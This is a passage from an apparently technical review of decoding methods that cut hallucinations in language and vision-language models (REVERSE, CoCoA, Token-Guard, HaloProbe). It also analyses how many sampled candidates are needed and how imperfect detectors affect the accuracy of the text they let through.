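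It does so only roughly. For the average to be 7.2, CHAIR in the flagged descriptions must have been about 8.4 before correction, which is not very far above 5.1. Many alarms were probably false. Without resampling, the trained model put a hallucinated object in 36.3% of its descriptions. Even if the program flagged all of these, at least 42% of the flagged descriptions had no hallucinated object by AMBER's count. Some of these alarms may have been for errors that AMBER's object count misses, such as a wrong colour.

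False alarms are less harmful if the new phrase is also true, and the researchers report that resampling never turned a correct noun phrase into a hallucinated one. However, resampling reduces coverage and generates more text. Their slides report 3.05 times as many tokens with up to 50 rounds of correction.

The paper doesn't report the share of corrections that succeeded within the allowed attempts, the number of phrases that failed ten times in a row, or the number of descriptions that ended with the notice. It reports only that about 1.5% of all cases contain hallucinations and that a single new attempt resolves over half of them, without defining a case. A case can't be a description, because 30.4% of descriptions still contained a hallucinated object after correction. It may be a phrase, but then the figure doesn't show how many attempts the remaining phrases took or whether they ever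 passed.

If the unflagged descriptions stayed at 5.1, the final average of 6.0 implies that correction lowered CHAIR in the flagged ones from roughly 8.4 to 6.5, leaving more than three quarters of their hallucination rate. The paper doesn't show how much of the remainder came from errors that the detector missed and how much from phrases still flagged when the attempts ran out. The difference matters because the user is warned only about the second kind, while text containing the first looks as though it had been checked.

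Wu and colleagues report that REVERSE hallucinated slightly less and covered more objects as the temperature rose, while other methods got worse on both. They also allowed more local retries in this experiment, which may explain some of the benefit.

### Questions that the image cannot answer

Like SHARS, REVERSE suits open-ended descriptions better than questions with one right answer. Sometimes the image doesn't contain the answer. HaloQuest, a benchmark of more than 600 questions, includes some with a false premise (for example, asking the colour of a hat that nobody is wearing) and some that the image gives too little information to answer.

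On such questions REVERSE often produced an empty reply, a kind of abstention that SHARS also allows. Wu and colleagues treated an empty reply as a sign that the question was unanswerable. They then ran the model again with an added instruction to point out false premises or missing information instead of answering directly. The accuracy of LLaVA-v1.5 7B on HaloQuest, in per cent, was:

| Version | All questions | False premise | Too little information | Visually difficult |
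|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 22.6 | 17.1 | 10.7 | 39.5 |
| REVERSE, τ = 0.003 | 30.7 | 31.8 | 26.9 | 31.5 |
| REVERSE, τ = 0.0003 | 32.3 | 29.4 | 58.8 | 18.7 |

The large gains are on questions where the model should object, which the second prompt tells it to do. The other methods in the comparison used only the benchmark's own prompts. Giving the unmodified model the same instruction whenever it seemed unsure would show how much of the gain comes from the prompt and how much from the detector.

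On visually difficult questions, which do have answers, accuracy fell by more than half at the stricter threshold. This probably happened for the same reason that coverage fell, since a program that rejects nearly every doubtful phrase also rejects many correct answers. For LLaVA-v1.5, the stricter threshold raised the overall average by only 1.6 points over the looser one, so the result depends heavily on how many unanswerable questions the benchmark contains.

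Resampling had almost no effect on yes/no questions. The researchers raised the threshold to 0.5 for these, and LLaVA-v1.5 scored 74.2 on AMBER's yes/no questions with REVERSE and 74.7 without it. They explain that a one-word answer leaves little to revise, and that a hint listing "Yes" as potentially incorrect gives the model nothing new to reason from.

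## CoCoA, Token-Guard and HaloProbe: three other ways to score candidates

REVERSE needs a retrained model. Three other methods from 2026 leave the model's parameters unchanged and differ mainly in how they score candidates. CoCoA uses disagreement between the model's middle layers, Token-Guard uses the similarity of new text to the text before it, and HaloProbe uses a trained classifier that estimates whether each object named in an image description is in the image.

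### CoCoA: disagreement between middle layers

*Listen to the Layers* builds on earlier findings that language models retrieve facts mainly in their middle layers. Its hypothesis is that the representation of a fact the model has learned stays stable through those layers, while the representation of an invented fact keeps changing. CoCoA, the paper's decoding method, computes a score from this instability without training or labelled examples.

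For each candidate chunk, the program averages the hidden states of the chunk's tokens at every layer, which gives one vector $H_l$ for layer $l$. Two layers disagree to the extent that their vectors point in different directions, measured as 1 minus their cosine similarity. The disagreement score averages this over neighbouring middle layers:

$$D(S) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=m}^{n-1}\bigl(1 - \cos(H_l, H_{l+1})\bigr)$$

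Here $m$ and $n$ are the first and last middle layers and $N$ is the number of middle layers. The middle layers are the middle third of the network, or layers 10 to 21 in a 32-layer model. A second version compares each middle layer with the final layer instead.

CoCoA generates candidates only when an alternative token is at least 0.3 times as probable as the most probable one. The model then continues from the most probable token and from each alternative that meets the threshold, producing one candidate chunk per token, so the number of candidates depends on how uncertain the model is. The chunks can differ in length. If no alternative meets the threshold, CoCoA continues with greedy decoding. In the museum story, probabilities of 55% and 45% for the two prices would produce two candidates. If the model gave the wrong price 80% and the right one 20%, the right price would fall below the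 cut-off of 24%, and CoCoA would keep the error without scoring anything.

The plain version subtracts a penalty from the log-probability of the chunk, and the gated version multiplies the two:

$$\text{plain} = \log p_S - \alpha D(S) \qquad \text{gated} = \log p_S\,\bigl(1 + \alpha D(S)\bigr)$$

The program keeps the candidate with the highest score, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With invented values and $\alpha = 1$, the scores might be:

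| Candidate | Probability | Log-probability | Disagreement | Plain score | Gated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £4.2m after a public appeal | 0.40 | −0.92 | 0.60 | −1.52 | −1.47 |
| £2.4m after a public appeal | 0.33 | −1.11 | 0.20 | −1.31 | −1.33 |

The wrong price is more probable, but both versions choose the right one.

In the plain version, the penalty varies only with the disagreement measured for each candidate. In the gated version, the penalty is $\alpha D(S)$ times $-\log p_S$, so it also increases as the chunk becomes less probable. With $\alpha = 1$ and a disagreement of 0.5, a chunk with a probability of 0.9 loses 0.05 and one with a probability of 0.05 loses 1.5, about 28 times as much. The researchers reason that hallucinations mostly occur at the edge of what a model knows, so the method should intervene little where the model is confident. The drawback is that a confident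 error gets almost no penalty.

The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to attract popular misconceptions. The prompt told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each answer was truthful, which includes a refusal, and whether it was informative, which does not. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent:

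| Method | Truthful | Informative | Refusals | Truthful, refusals excluded | Informative, refusals excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 66.0 | 57.3 | 13.5 | 60.7 | 65.9 |
| Candidate chunks, no penalty (α = 0) | 76.3 | 55.4 | 23.3 | 71.9 | 72.2 |
| Gated CoCoA (α = 1) | 80.0 | 62.8 | 22.1 | 73.7 | 82.6 |

In the middle row, α is 0, so the program ignores disagreement between layers and keeps the most probable chunk. This alone provides about 10 of the 14 points of extra truthfulness. Among the questions that the model answered, the disagreement penalty adds only 1.8 points of truthfulness but more than 10 points of informativeness, which is odd for a signal meant to detect false statements. Choosing the most probable of several chunks resembles beam search, which was a strong baseline in Malon and Zhu's tests, but the CoCoA experiments don't include beam search.

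The sample may also be smaller than 817 answers, since no whole number of correct answers out of 817 rounds to 80.00% or 66.00%. In the main comparison for this model, every truthfulness score that includes refusals is a multiple of 0.25 points, which would fit 400 scored answers. The informativeness scores don't follow this pattern, so the true sample size is uncertain. With either 400 or 817 answers, a difference of 1.8 points could easily be due to chance.

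On a combined measure, truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, gated CoCoA raised Llama's score from 37.8 to 50.2 and Mistral 7B's from 49.9 to 53.4. On the three Qwen2.5 models, it scored 0.2 to 2.5 points below greedy decoding, partly because the 14-billion-parameter model refused far more often, 37% of the time against 23%.

Gains on other tasks were also uneven. The share of one-sentence XSum summaries that Gemini judged truthful rose from 73.1% to 76.9% for Llama, a gain of about two standard errors on 1,000 articles. On SAMSum, a set of chat conversations to summarise, it rose from 73.0% to 74.3%, a change within the noise. For Qwen2.5 14B on Natural Questions, it fell from 89.8% to 89.0%.

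The researchers varied α and the choice of layers, but not the number or length of candidates. On TruthfulQA, values of α between 1 and 6 gave combined scores of 49 to 50, and values of 10 or more gave about 44. Measuring disagreement across all layers instead of the middle third lowered the score from 48.1 to 42.8. CoCoA took only about 1.3 times as long per token as greedy decoding because it branches just at uncertain points.

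### Token-Guard: checking tokens, fragments and whole answers

Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), in *Token-Guard*, score text at three levels and can regenerate what fails. The first level is the single token. Lookback Lens cannot rank single tokens, but Token-Guard can, because it runs the model on each candidate token first and takes the hidden state that results, from the second-to-last layer. The token's score is

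$$F(a) = 0.6\,\cos(h_a, \bar h) + 0.4\,P(a)$$

where $h_a$ is the candidate's hidden state, $\bar h$ is the average hidden state of the tokens accepted so far, and $P(a)$ is the token's probability. For the first token of an answer, the average over the prompt takes the place of $\bar h$. The researchers call this a hallucination score, although a higher value means more reliable text. A token passes at 0.4 or above.

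In the museum story, the two prices would probably have similar hidden states. If both had a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the earlier text, £4.2m, with a probability of 55%, would score 0.52 and £2.4m would score 0.48. Both would pass, and the wrong price, £4.2m, would score higher. Similarity can also outweigh probability, since a token with a similarity of 0.7 passes even if its probability is near zero. The published selection rule gives every passing token the same value and doesn't specify how to choose among them.

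Consecutive accepted tokens form a fragment, whose score has three parts:

- half is the average token score, with more weight on the more reliable tokens
- 30% is consistency, which is higher when neighbouring tokens have similar hidden states
- 20% is alignment, the similarity between the fragment and the average hidden state of the prompt

Token-Guard accepts a fragment that scores at least 0.75 and discards one that scores below 0.55. For scores in between, the model rewrites the lowest-scoring token and its two neighbours up to three times, and the program drops the fragment if it still falls short. Like SHARS, Token-Guard tries to save the good part of a mixed chunk, but it repairs three tokens at a time instead of selecting single facts. Alignment compares the fragment with an average over the entire prompt, which would hardly change if one price in a long article were different.

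At the third level, the program groups the accepted fragments into candidate chains of reasoning, scores each chain for factual support and coherence, and regenerates if the combined score is below 0.7. After two unsuccessful rounds, it returns "cannot answer". Token-Guard is therefore a form of rejection that falls back on abstention, though the results tables don't show how often it abstained. The formula for factual support appears to contain an error, because its weights already add up to 1 but it then divides by the number of fragments. As written, a chain of two or more fragments could never score above 0.5 for factual support.

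Zhu and colleagues also offer a proof that checking tokens reduces hallucination. It shows that the average hallucination score falls if a method makes high-scoring tokens less likely. That is true of any score, so the proof gives no evidence that this one is related to truth. The proof also treats a high score as a sign of error, whereas the main text treats a low score as a sign of error.

The evidence for Token-Guard comes from experiments on seven sets of questions, most of them about a supplied document. The main measure was F1, here the word overlap between an answer and a reference answer. One question asked how many yards an American football player scored in the first half, and the reference answer was 61. Guided decoding and predictive decoding both answered 148, his total rushing yards, and got 0. Token-Guard gave the right number but scored only 66.7, the score of a two-word answer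 that contains the one-word reference. F1 therefore depends on wording as well as correctness.

The baselines all explore more than one line of text, except chain-of-thought, which writes out its reasoning once. Guided decoding is a beam search in which the model rates its own reasoning steps. Predictive decoding looks ahead at possible future text before it commits to a step, and tree-of-thought explores several next steps as branches. The table gives average F1 over the seven datasets, and the average time and number of generated tokens per example on four of them:

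| Method | F1, Llama 3.1 8B | F1, Qwen3-8B | Seconds | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 28.3 | 44.3 | not given | not given |
| Chain-of-thought | 34.6 | 45.1 | 10 | 777 |
| Tree-of-thought | 33.3 | 45.1 | 54 | 3,537 |
| Predictive decoding | 24.4 | 23.7 | 96 | 8,226 |
| Guided decoding | 34.7 | 45.8 | 119 | 15,295 |
| Token-Guard | 51.0 | 54.0 | 113 | 12,113 |

Token-Guard beat the best baseline by 16.3 points on Llama and 8.2 on Qwen3. It was about as slow as guided decoding and nearly 12 times slower than chain-of-thought. Its time per example ranged from 32 seconds on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, to 301 seconds on questions about COVID-19 research.

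Part of the lead may come from the prompt. Token-Guard starts with instructions written for each dataset, such as to use only numbers and entities that the passage mentions, and Zhu and colleagues don't make clear whether the baselines had the same instructions. The ablation suggests that this matters a good deal:

| Version | F1, history questions | F1, RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| Full Token-Guard | 68.5 | 43.9 |
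| Without the special prompt | 55.2 | 32.5 |
| Without token scoring | 47.5 | 27.1 |
| Without fragment scoring | 60.1 | 39.2 |
| Without the check on whole chains | 63.1 | 41.1 |
| Guided decoding, for comparison | 56.0 | 22.2 |

Without its special prompt, Token-Guard was no better than guided decoding on the history questions, though it kept a ten-point lead on RAGTruth, a set of tasks based on supplied passages. Removing token scoring hurt performance more than removing the two later checks combined, which is surprising for such a simple formula.

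Two further results limit the claim that Token-Guard is a general improvement. Self-RAG, a model trained to retrieve documents and criticise its own output, averaged 51.8 on the same datasets, slightly ahead of Token-Guard, although Token-Guard scored higher on four of the seven. With a 3-billion-parameter model on RAGTruth, Token-Guard scored 15.7 and chain-of-thought scored 32.7. The researchers attribute Token-Guard's low score to the long contexts.

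No experiment varied only the number of candidate tokens or only the length of fragments. A grid search varied the number of retries together with four other settings, and F1 ranged from 45 to 57 while the time per example ranged from 95 to 206 seconds. The best setting took almost twice as long as the one the researchers chose. The chosen setting's F1 and time in the grid search are identical to the main results, 51.03 and 113.29 seconds, so they seem to have tuned on the same data they report results on. This probably didn't inflate the result much, because they passed over higher-scoring settings to save time.

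### HaloProbe: the probability that an object is really there

*HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) returns to image descriptions, with a detector that runs outside the model. At each step, the vision-language model samples five candidates of 20 tokens at a temperature of 0.5, and the program keeps one. The paper calls this beam search, but it is selection with k = 5 in the sense used here, because the other four candidates are discarded.

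The detector estimates, for each object word, the probability that the object is in the image. One possible signal is how strongly the model attends to the image when it writes the word. Earlier research found more attention for real objects, and Zohrabi and colleagues show that this is partly because attention to the image falls as a description gets longer, while hallucinated objects tend to come later. At the same position in the text, hallucinated objects often get as much attention as real ones, or more.

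HaloProbe therefore separates the position of a word from what happens inside the model. One small network, $f$, takes 4,102 inputs, almost all of them attention statistics for individual heads. Its training data contain equal numbers of real and hallucinated objects for any given position and number of repetitions, so it can't rely on position alone. A second network, $g$, uses only the position and the repetition count, with the real proportions. The two estimates combine by Bayes' rule:

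$$P(\text{real}) = \frac{f g}{f g + (1-f)(1-g)}$$

Suppose $f$ is 0.6 for two objects. The probability of being real is 0.97 for an object that comes early, where 95% of objects are real, and 0.69 for one that comes late, where only 60% are. On LLaVA-1.5, the full detector had an AUROC of 93.5%.

To rank the candidates, the program counts the objects that the detector considers hallucinated and those it considers real:

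$$S = n_{\text{hal}} + p_{\text{hal}} - \beta\,(n_{\text{real}} + p_{\text{real}})$$

The $n$ terms are the counts, the $p$ terms add up the detector's confidence in each verdict, mainly to break ties, and the lowest score wins. The $\beta$ term rewards a candidate for naming real objects. Without it, the safest candidate would be one that names nothing, which is how REVERSE lost coverage at its strict threshold. Take the photograph of a woman on a bench beside a bicycle again, with invented confidences of 0.9 for the bicycle and 0.8 for the dog:

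| Candidate | Hallucinated | Real | Score with β = 0 | Score with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| next to a bicycle and a dog | dog | bicycle | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| next to a bicycle | none | bicycle | 0 | −0.19 |
| and enjoying a quiet moment | none | none | 0 | 0 |

With β at 0, the second and third candidates tie. With β at 0.1, the value the researchers used, the candidate with the bicycle wins. But 0.1 is a small reward. If the detector flags an object as hallucinated whenever it is more likely absent than present, it takes at least eight additional real objects to make up for one hallucinated object, and a 20-token chunk rarely has room for eight. In practice, the program first avoids flagged objects, then uses coverage to choose among the remaining candidates.

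The formula counts mentions, so it rewards each repeated mention of the same real object. One sample description mentions handbags four times, while the ordinary beam search output for that photograph mentions none. This is only one case, but counting distinct objects instead would remove the incentive to repeat them.

Zohrabi and colleagues tested the method on 500 COCO photographs with five models, including two recent ones, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. CHAIR is again the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image. F1 combines this accuracy with coverage of the objects that are. All figures are in per cent, with ordinary beam search before the arrow and HaloProbe after it:

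| Model | Descriptions with a hallucinated object | CHAIR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 52.0 → 25.2 | 15.6 → 7.2 | 74.6 → 76.1 |
| Shikra | 44.2 → 19.6 | 13.6 → 5.8 | 74.5 → 74.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 31.6 → 10.3 | 10.5 → 4.1 | 69.2 → 69.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 25.8 → 15.6 | 7.9 → 4.9 | 74.9 → 75.2 |
| InternVL3.5 | 34.6 → 15.0 | 9.5 → 5.2 | 73.7 → 74.0 |

HaloProbe reduced hallucinations by 38% to 61%, as measured by CHAIR, while F1 barely changed. If accuracy is 100% minus CHAIR, the F1 scores imply that coverage fell by only about one to four points, a much better trade-off than REVERSE's at its strict threshold. The CHAIR software that scored the test also labelled the detector's training objects, in other photographs from COCO, so HaloProbe may do less well on objects and images unlike those in that collection.

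The researchers didn't vary the number of candidates, their length or β. They did compare selection with a method that needs no extra candidates. The model writes one description, HaloProbe flags the doubtful objects, and OpenAI's GPT-5 deletes them. The table shows the percentage of LLaVA-1.5 descriptions that still had a hallucinated object, with parts of the detector removed:

| Detector | Selection among five candidates | Deletion from a greedy description |
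|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary decoding) | 52.0 | 51.6 |
| Complete | 25.2 | 17.6 |
| Without attention for individual heads | 26.4 | 20.0 |
| Without position and repetition | 29.2 | 37.4 |
| Without the two-network design | 25.5 | 28.8 |

With the complete detector, deletion removed more hallucinations than selection on LLaVA-1.5. This may be because deletion can always remove a flagged object, while selection has to keep one of the five candidates even if they all contain a flagged object. On MiniGPT-4 and InternVL3.5, the two methods performed about equally well.

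Selection was also much less sensitive to detector quality. Removing position and repetition made deletion far worse but worsened selection by only four points. This is expected because five candidates that continue the same text have nearly the same positions, so errors in how the detector treats position mostly cancel out. Deletion, like rejection, applies one threshold to the whole description, so it needs scores that are comparable from beginning to end.

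### Differences between the three signals

CoCoA scores a chunk by its path through the model's layers and needs neither labels nor a source. Token-Guard scores mostly by similarity to earlier text, so a wrong detail that fits the context can score well. Its weights are set by grid search. HaloProbe is the only one of the three that learns from labelled errors, and it works only for things a program can list, such as objects. None was tested on long answers written without a source, the task SHARS was designed for. CoCoA's answers from memory on TruthfulQA were short, Token-Guard's only open-domain test (StrategyQA) scored just the accuracy of the final answer, and HaloProbe always had an image. All the results come from the teams that built the methods. The CoCoA team also wrote its own version of one baseline, Diver, which chooses among spans in a similar way, because Diver's developers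 had not released their code.

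## How many candidates are needed, and how often none is clean

Lookback Lens draws eight candidates for every chunk, HaloProbe draws five, and REVERSE allows up to 50 corrections per description. The number needed depends mainly on the clean rate p, the probability that a single candidate at a given point in the text is clean. Two or three candidates are enough when p is high, but a hundred may not include a clean one if p is close to zero.

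### The chance that no candidate is clean

A single candidate is hallucinated with probability 1 − p. The program draws all k candidates independently from the same accepted text, so the probabilities multiply:

$$P(\text{no clean candidate}) = (1-p)^k$$

In the museum story, suppose the model gives the right price 45% of the time. The chance that eight candidates all contain a wrong price is 0.55⁸, or 0.8%. The table shows the same calculation for other clean rates, with the number of candidates that gives a 99% chance of at least one clean one:

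| Clean rate | None clean, k = 5 | k = 8 | k = 16 | k = 64 | Candidates needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.002% | almost 0 | 7 |
| 20% | 33% | 17% | 2.8% | almost 0 | 21 |
| 10% | 59% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% | 44 |
| 2% | 90% | 85% | 72% | 27% | 228 |

For small p, the number needed is roughly 4.6 divided by p, so halving the clean rate doubles it.

The clean rate depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. Top-p sampling can reduce it to zero by excluding every token that could begin a clean chunk, and then drawing more candidates doesn't help.

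The number of candidates needed also depends on the length of the chunk. Suppose a sentence contains four facts, and the model independently gets each one right 80% of the time. The whole sentence is clean 41% of the time, and eight drafts of it all contain an error 1.5% of the time. If the program could check each fact separately, with eight candidates for each, the chance that all eight would be wrong for at least one fact would be about 0.001%. Short chunks therefore need far fewer candidates, but they are harder for detectors to judge.

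### Why the average clean rate misleads

A model's clean rate varies from chunk to chunk. It may be very high for a chunk about a famous painter's birthplace and very low for one about where an obscure painter trained. Two models with the same average clean rate can therefore need very different numbers of candidates.

Suppose first that p is 0.5 at every point. Eight candidates all fail 0.4% of the time. Now suppose that p varies from point to point and is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average is still 0.5, but the chance that no candidate is clean is now the average of $(1-p)^k$ over all those values:

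$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

That is 11% for eight candidates and 6% for 16. In the most extreme case, the model always gets half of the points right and always gets the other half wrong:

| How the clean rate varies (average 50% in each case) | None clean, k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 16 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% at every point | 50% | 0.4% | 0.002% | almost 0 |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 100% | 50% | 11% | 5.9% | 1.5% |
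| 100% at half of the points, 0 at the others | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Most failures occur at the points where the model has the least knowledge. In the evenly spread case with k = 8, the fifth of points with a clean rate below 20% cause 87% of the failures. Doubling the number of candidates to 16 only about halves the failure rate in this case, whereas it makes failure 256 times rarer when p is fixed at 0.5.

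A run of bad drafts is also evidence that p is low. In the evenly spread case, the first draft is clean half the time, but after eight bad drafts in a row, the ninth has only a one in ten chance of being clean. A program that stops after a few failures therefore gives up mostly where further sampling would rarely have helped.

Researchers already use repeated sampling to sort questions by how well a model knows the answer. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looked for trivia questions about which MiMo-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, had partial knowledge, by drawing eight answers to each question and keeping the questions with both right and wrong answers. Resampling can help with these questions, but it can't help if the model never produces the right answer and isn't necessary if the model always does. If clean rates (here, the chance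 that a sampled answer is right) were spread evenly between 0 and 1, one question in nine would have no right answer among the eight, so comparing the actual share with one in nine would be a simple test of how uneven a model's knowledge is.

### How failures add up in long answers

A 400-token answer has 50 chunks of eight tokens. If the program fails to find a clean candidate for 2% of chunks, the chance that the whole answer is clean is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, even with a perfect detector. For 90% of such answers to be fully clean, the failure rate per chunk would have to be about 0.2%.

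This calculation accounts for snowballing, where one error leads to others, because it uses the chance of failure at each chunk given that everything before it is clean. But it assumes that all answers are equally difficult. Suppose instead that the failure rate is 10% per chunk in the fifth of answers that are about obscure subjects, and zero in the rest. The average is still 2%, but about 80% of answers are fully clean. Uneven knowledge makes it harder for extra candidates to eliminate failures, but it also concentrates the failures in fewer answers.

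Choosing among whole answers is much less likely to produce a fully clean answer than choosing among candidates for each chunk. If each of an answer's 50 chunks is clean 90% of the time, only 0.5% of whole answers are clean throughout, and a set of 64 has no clean answer 72% of the time. With eight candidates per chunk, every chunk would almost always have at least one clean candidate. Selecting the best of 64 whole answers can still reduce the number of errors, but the result will usually contain some.

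### What an imperfect detector lets through

So far the detector has been perfect. Real detectors reject some clean chunks and pass some hallucinated ones, and this matters a great deal for rejection, which continues until something passes. Let $s$ be the share of clean chunks that pass and $f$ the share of hallucinated chunks that pass. A single draft passes with probability $ps + (1-p)f$, so if there is no limit on attempts,

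$$P(\text{clean} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f} \qquad \text{average number of draws} = \frac{1}{ps+(1-p)f}$$

With $s$ = 0.9 and $f$ = 0.2, which would be a fairly good detector, the results are:

| Clean rate | Drafts that pass | Average draws | Accepted chunks that are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83% | 1.2 | 98% |
| 50% | 55% | 1.8 | 82% |
| 20% | 34% | 2.9 | 53% |
| 2% | 21% | 4.7 | 8% |
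| 0 | 20% | 5.0 | 0 |

When every chunk the model samples is wrong, rejection still accepts one after five draws on average. Passing the detector multiplies the odds that a chunk is clean by $s/f$, which is 4.5 here. The odds rise from 1:1 to 4.5:1 at a clean rate of 50%, and from 1:49 to 4.5:49 at 2%. Allowing more attempts makes it more likely that some chunk passes, but doesn't change these odds.

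A limit on attempts is therefore part of the method's accuracy, and not just a way to save time. Suppose the model has a clean rate of 90% at half of the points in its answers and 2% at the other half. The same detector judges the drafts, and the program leaves out a chunk if every attempt fails. For every 100 points in the text:

| Attempts allowed | Chunks accepted | Of these, clean | Of these, hallucinated | Clean share |
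|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 41 | 11 | 79% |
| 3 | 75 | 51 | 25 | 67% |
| 10 | 96 | 53 | 43 | 55% |
| No limit | 100 | 53 | 47 | 53% |

The first two retries add about nine clean chunks and 14 hallucinated ones. Removing the limit adds only two more clean chunks and 22 more hallucinated ones. With a detector of this quality, sampling until a chunk passes mostly lets errors through at the points where the model lacks the information to answer correctly.

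Selection has a related weakness. With two candidates, the program ends up with a clean chunk if both are clean, or if one is clean and the detector ranks it higher. If $A$ is the chance that the detector ranks a clean candidate above a hallucinated one at the same point, then

$$P(\text{clean}) = p^2 + 2p(1-p)A$$

With two candidates and a clean rate of 50%, a detector with $A$ = 0.9 produces a clean chunk 70% of the time, compared with 75% for a perfect detector and 50% for a random choice. At a clean rate of 2%, the same detector produces a clean chunk 3.6% of the time and a perfect one 4.0%, so a better detector barely helps because a clean candidate is rarely available. Adding candidates makes it more likely that the set includes a clean one, but also that it includes a hallucinated one that the detector scores very highly.

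These calculations assume that $s$ and $f$ are the same at every point. That is probably optimistic, because many detectors are least accurate on the errors that the model is most confident about.

### Errors that the model repeats

When a model gives the same wrong answer in nearly every sample, its clean rate at that point is near zero. The draws are still independent and the formula still applies, but few or none of the candidates are worth choosing. On errors like these, the agreement-based detector that Tan and colleagues tested performed close to chance.

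More candidates can make matters worse if the detector relies on agreement. Suppose the model gives the right price 20% of the time and the same wrong price 80% of the time, and the program keeps whichever price the majority of samples contain:

| Samples | At least one has the right price | The majority has the right price |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 5.8% |
| 15 | 96% | 0.4% |

With 15 samples, the right price is almost always among the candidates, but the program almost never picks it. Malon and Zhu's overlap score favours common details as a majority vote does, though it isn't strictly one.

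Sampling alone can't show whether a claim that appears in most candidates is true. A detector can, if it compares each candidate with a supplied document or image, or if it was trained on labelled errors. It still needs at least one correct candidate to choose.

### Experiments with different numbers of candidates

The clearest evidence about k comes from Gunjal and colleagues, whose comparison of 16 and 64 whole image descriptions dates from 2023. People marked the inaccurate words in descriptions of 50 photographs. The share of inaccurate words, leaving out subjective commentary, was as follows:

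| Model | Greedy decoding | Best of 16 | Best of 64 | Worst of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 29% | 18% | 13% | 47% |
| LLaVA | 19.5% | 16.6% | not tested | not tested |
| mPLUG-OWL | 52.4% | 29.3% | not tested | not tested |

For InstructBLIP, the first 16 descriptions reduced error by 11 percentage points, and another 48 reduced it by only five more. This pattern could come from an uneven clean rate or from a detector that increasingly picks descriptions it has misjudged, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. With only 50 photographs, the size of the final five-point gain is also uncertain.

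The "worst of 64" column is a useful control. The researchers kept the description that the detector scored lowest, and almost half of its words were inaccurate. If the detector had no information, keeping its lowest-scored description would have worked as well as keeping its highest-scored one. The 34-point gap between the two shows that the samples varied a great deal and that the detector could tell good ones from bad ones. Most other resampling experiments lack this evidence.

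Choosing among 16 descriptions also reduced errors for the other two models, by 44% for mPLUG-OWL and 15% for LLaVA, even though the detector had learned only from InstructBLIP's descriptions. (Gunjal and colleagues' abstract gives 57% for mPLUG-OWL, which doesn't match the scores in their results.) Resampling can help even when a model's error rate is high. mPLUG-OWL made many errors, but they evidently differed from sample to sample, so there was often a better description to pick.

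Experiments with chunk-by-chunk methods provide much less evidence about k. None of the tests of Lookback Lens, HaloProbe, Token-Guard or REVERSE varied the number of candidates or retries on its own. The Paper Notes summary of SHARS reports that extra computation, within reasonable limits, consistently improved factual precision. But SHARS can use computation for the detector's questions and answers as well as for new drafts, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the number of drafts.

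Mudgal and colleagues compared different numbers of candidates for block-by-block selection, but they selected for general qualities such as helpfulness. Those results may not carry over to selecting for truthfulness, because a model can nearly always write a somewhat more helpful sentence but sometimes can't write a true one.

### What the remaining errors reveal

The natural way to choose k would be to count how often all k candidates are hallucinated. Chuang and colleagues don't report this figure for their eight candidates, nor do Gunjal and colleagues for their sets of 16 and 64 descriptions, or Wu and colleagues for phrases that used up all their attempts. The Paper Notes summary of SHARS doesn't include it either.

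If every candidate for a chunk is hallucinated, the finished text must contain a hallucination, so the share of texts with an error is an upper limit on the share that had a chunk with no clean candidate. With Lookback Lens, 41.4% of the short XSum summaries still contained an error. For a summary of five chunks with equal and independent failure rates, that means at most about a 10% chance per chunk that no candidate is clean. With the large entailment model and 16-token chunks, 37.9% of summaries contained an error, so the limit for that chunk length is slightly lower.

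The final error rates don't set a lower limit on how often no candidate is clean, because a clean candidate may have been available at every point and the detector may have missed some of them. On XSum, with eight candidates of eight tokens, the weakest detectors based on hidden states left errors in about 52% of summaries, while Lookback Lens left errors in about 41%. The weaker detectors therefore seem to have passed over text that would have been clean in roughly one summary in ten. A better detector than any of these might find more clean candidates.

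Error rates for whole descriptions are even harder to interpret. A description with one wrong object and ten right ones counts as hallucinated, but the wrong object may have come from one bad chunk, from several, or from an error that the detector could not detect because the chunk ended too early.

The results for SHARS without rewriting come closest to a count of sets in which every candidate failed. According to the Paper Notes summary, Li and colleagues got answers to 54.4% of prompts when the model moved on from rejected sentences, and to 40.1% when it sampled the same sentence again at a higher temperature. So for roughly half of the prompts, every draft at the very start of the answer failed the detector's test, though some of those drafts must have been clean sentences that the detector wrongly rejected.

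For their training data, Gunjal and colleagues sampled four descriptions for each of 4,000 images, and people labelled the errors in all 16,000. The share of images with an error in all four descriptions would estimate the failure rate for whole descriptions at k = 4. The number of images with one, two, three or four clean descriptions would show how much the clean rate varies between images.

To measure how often all eight candidates are wrong for chunks, someone would need to pick points in real answers, draw eight candidates at each, and check them all against a reliable source. With 300 points, that means 2,400 short checks. If the true rate were 11%, the estimate would have a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, precise enough to show whether eight candidates are nearly always sufficient or regularly all wrong.

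### How good detectors are on long text

Without a source to check against, errors are much harder to detect in long answers than in short ones, and two results from 2025 appear to conflict on whether a model's internal signals help at all. *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* reports the more negative result. In Llama 3 8B's answers to 200 broad factual prompts, Google Search results supported 2,394 claims and contradicted 223. On a balanced sample of 446 of these claims, token probability and entropy did not reliably distinguish true claims from false ones. This held when they were averaged over all tokens, over the least certain tokens, or over only the tokens that name entities.

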